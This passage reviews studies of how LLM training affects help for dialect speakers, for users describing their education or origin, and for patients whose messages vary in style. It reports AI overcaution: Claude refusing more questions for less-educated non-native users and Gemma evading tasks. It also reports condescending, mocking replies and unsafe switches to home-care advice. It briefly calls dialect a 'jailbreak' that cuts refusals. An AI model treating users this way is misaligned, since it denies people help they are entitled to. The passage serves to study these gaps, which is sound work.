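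Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama to give each African American English tweet the same scores it had given the standard version, a method similar to the consistency training described earlier. This reduced the bias on several traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement often disappeared when it rated them side by side.

### Does training help some speakers more than others?

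In a study cited by Kondapally and colleagues, Fleisig and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 informal prompts by native speakers of ten English dialects. Response quality was lower for some dialects, partly because the models understood them less well. Better comprehension need not reduce prejudice, however. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models were better at processing African American English but more prejudiced against its speakers.

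Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, measured comprehension before and after each stage of training. They used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints about a secret word and the other guesses it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. The model read each transcript up to the point just before the correct guess, then had to name the word. The Mistral 7B base model got about 8% right in all three kinds of English. Two versions with different supervised fine-tuning gained these percentage points:

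| Fine-tuned model | Indian English | Nigerian English | American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 15.2 | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 20.3 | 27.9 | 36.3 |

The first stage of training helped speakers of every dialect, but Indian English speakers gained only a little over half as much as Americans. Among the models tested, the largest gap between dialects was 17.1 points after training, compared with about 1 point before it. Most of the gap on this task appeared before preference training, which had much less effect, although it did significantly improve one model's results in American English. GPT-4, rather than people, supplied the preferences for both Mistral-based models, so the result provides little evidence about human raters.

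It's also possible that fine-tuning revealed a gap that already existed. A base model that can barely play the game will score close to zero in every dialect, even if it understands American English best. Once fine-tuning teaches it to play, its better understanding of American English shows in its scores.

The conversations also differed. Ryan and colleagues kept only games in which the human player guessed the word, but some groups of speakers may still have given hints that were harder for the model. Their experiment comes closer to testing whether two groups get equally good help with what they actually say, whereas Hofmann and colleagues used matched tweets to test whether the same message gets equal treatment in two wordings. A chatbot could treat matched messages equally and still serve one group worse, for instance because that group asks more about banks or medicines that the model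 has little information about. Fixing that would take better information about those subjects, rather than teaching the model to ignore phrasing.

Withholding training that helps everyone would make no sense as a way to close the gap. But average performance can improve even when one group benefits little, and a developer who tests only American English wouldn't notice.

### When users say who they are

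*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) put a short biography of the user before each question, and varied the user's education, English proficiency and country while keeping the question the same. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

On TruthfulQA, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than without a user biography. On SciQ, Claude was also significantly less accurate for less educated users, while GPT-4's small drops could be due to chance. The losses were largest for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of these users' questions, compared with 3.6% without a biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused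 them no more often than usual.

A user's education, which the biographies mentioned, can be a good reason to explain an answer in simpler words. But the questions were multiple choice, and a user's education doesn't change which option is correct. Claude once declined to answer a question because the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", even though it answered the same question for other users.

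Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of the Claude responses they examined for less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated ones. One response began "I tink da monkey gonna learn". This may have been mockery, but the model may also have treated the user's invented biography as a character to play. If so, some of the wrong answers could also have been role-play. The researchers acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures.

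These results concern what users say about themselves, not how they write. Haq and Saldías (2026) tried to separate the two in *Dialect vs Demographics*. They asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete about 2,200 fragments of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Some requests described the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Others gave no biography and used standard English, African American English or Singlish, the local English of Singapore.

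Qwen never refused. Gemma rarely refused outright, but it often avoided the task when the user gave a biography of any kind, for example by asking for the full prompt. It avoided the task 630 times, or about 28% of the time, when the user said he was Black. Based on the published totals, the rate for the White and Singaporean biographies must have averaged about 19%.

Among prompts without a biography, only Singlish clearly reduced evasions, from 95 with standard English to 16. African American English didn't reduce them; there were 116, an increase that could be chance. Haq and Saldías say that dialect works as a "jailbreak" because switching from a biography to dialect nearly eliminated refusals, but that switch also removed the biography.

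Dialect users sometimes got blunter answers. When asked about the politician Jesse Jackson Jr., the models mostly gave vague answers about "legal trouble" to users with Black and Singaporean biographies, but told dialect users that he had been convicted and gone to prison. Haq and Saldías treat this as a loss of protection, though someone who wanted to know what happened would probably find the blunter answer more helpful. They used only one request per dialect, such as "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so the results may depend on that wording, just as the politeness results may depend on particular insults.

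### Typing errors and emotional language in medical messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered 208 patient messages, 61 from invented cancer patients and 147 from Reddit. Programs added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or put the text in all capitals or all lower case. Llama 3 8B rewrote other copies to sound uncertain, with words such as "maybe", or colourful, with words such as "wow" and "really".

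GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a specialist medical model answered the messages. The researchers then checked whether each reply told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or get something like a lab test. The table shows only changes beyond the models' usual random variation, in percentage points. The second column covers cases where the model switched to advising home care although doctors' answers called for more care.

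| Change to the message | Home-care advice changed | Wrongly switched to home care |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful wording | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Extra spaces contain no medical information, so they shouldn't affect the advice. It's less clear whether the other changes should. "Maybe I have chest pain" describes a less certain symptom than "I have chest pain", and "really bad" may describe a worse symptom than "bad". If the models had read the colourful wording literally, though, they should have recommended more care.

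The published averages in this study don't match the rows they summarise, so some figures may be wrong. Gourabathina and colleagues also report that overall accuracy on these messages didn't change. If wrong advice to stay at home increased, the models must have made fewer mistakes of other kinds, such as calling in people who were fine at home. Wrongly telling patients to stay at home is worse than wasting their afternoon on an unnecessary appointment, because patients who miss care they need can die.

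In a separate test with 1,333 cases written by clinicians, the models' diagnoses became 5 to 9 points less accurate after every kind of change to the text. Capital letters reduced accuracy about as much as typing errors did. Either the models were sensitive to almost any change, or something else about the altered versions lowered all the scores.

The changes also affected men and women differently. After the researchers added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. Swapping the patient's gender shifted home-care advice by 7.8 points, slightly more than typing errors did.

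If medical students ignore a change in wording, it probably carries little medical information. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, made this comparison by showing uncertain and colourful messages to 36 students and a similar set of four models. They concluded that the models were more sensitive to style than the students were, based on mutual information. This measures how well the decisions on the original messages (a) predict those on the altered ones (b):

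MI = Σ P(a, b) log(P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)))

But this measure, mutual information, gives a low score to anyone who nearly always gives the same answer. The models almost never recommended home care and almost always recommended tests or other resources. A model that recommends home care in 2% of cases and never changes its decision would score about 0.10, using natural logarithms. A group of students who recommend it in 40% of cases and change their decision in one case out of five would score about 0.18, despite being less consistent. So the published comparison doesn't show that the students' decisions changed less. When the researchers turned case descriptions into conversations or summaries, they counted changed decisions instead, and the students changed theirs more often than the models did.

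The tone of other people's opinions quoted in a prompt may also affect the answer. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on medical questions dropped when the prompt included an outside opinion in assertive language. Llama 3 8B was less affected by assertiveness. A worried patient who writes "my sister is certain it's just heartburn" might therefore get worse advice than one who writes "my sister wonders if it's just heartburn."

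None of these medical experiments tests distress well. Adding "wow" to a message, for example, doesn't make its writer sound frightened. The most relevant result is still from Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training models to sound warmer raised their error rates most when users expressed sadness.

### Could raters and training prompts be the cause?

A narrow group of raters could cause such gaps without being prejudiced. Suppose raters choose the better answer 80% of the time when a prompt is in familiar English, but only 60% of the time when it is in a dialect they sometimes misread. A reward model that learns to predict their choices will score the better answer higher by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points in familiar English, but by only log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points in the dialect. If the chat model starts by giving both groups good answers 30% of the time and β is 1, training raises this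 to 63% for familiar English and 39% for the dialect. A shortage of dialect prompts would widen the gap, because the model would have to rely more on what it learned from other prompts.

Ryan and colleagues describe the people whose preferences shaped InstructGPT as mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found little African American English in the preference datasets used to train popular reward models. They tested 17 such models on 1,843 items in standard English, then on the same items translated by software into African American English. Accuracy fell by 4 points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of the models.

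A drop of 4 points may just mean that reward models handle unfamiliar wording badly. InternLM2 20B lost 4 points here, less than it lost with typing errors or paraphrases in Wu and colleagues' tests, though the items were somewhat different. As in those tests, the changes affected the answers as well as the prompts. For example, given the same prompt asking where to euthanise a sick dog, a reward model preferred a sympathetic answer when the answers were in standard English, but a refusal when they were in African American English.

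The reward models also gave higher scores to replies in standard English, even when the prompt was in African American English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. They also cite research in which speakers were frustrated at having to switch to standard English for good results. So it may be fine for the chatbot to answer in standard English, as long as users don't have to write in it to get good help.

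A biased reward model doesn't always produce a biased chatbot. Ryan and colleagues found that the Starling reward model rated statements about almost every other country more negatively than statements about the United States, yet the chatbot trained with it didn't seem to pick up this bias. Worse help for people who write in dialect may also start in pretraining, before any human feedback. Haq and Saldías cite work by Deas and colleagues, who found that African American Language made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major pretraining datasets, and that automatic quality filters removed a disproportionate share of it. A model trained on so little of a dialect may misunderstand it even if its raters are good.

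Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, but they didn't test this. Mire and colleagues offer the shortage of dialect in preference data only as a plausible, partial explanation. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions could also distort ratings. Raters who work under the same conditions may make the same mistakes, so hiring more of them would help less than it seems. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test, not a finding about a particular chatbot.

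To test whether raters cause these gaps, researchers would have to change the raters and retrain the model. None of the studies of dialect, education or medical messages did this. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. It compares training on everyone's preferences with training that gives more weight to demographically balanced panels chosen by lottery, using PRISM, a collection of conversations and ratings that records the raters' demographics. But PRISM's raters also wrote the prompts, so changing whose ratings count also changes the training prompts. If a balanced panel produced a fairer chatbot, it would be hard to tell whether the ratings or the prompts were responsible.
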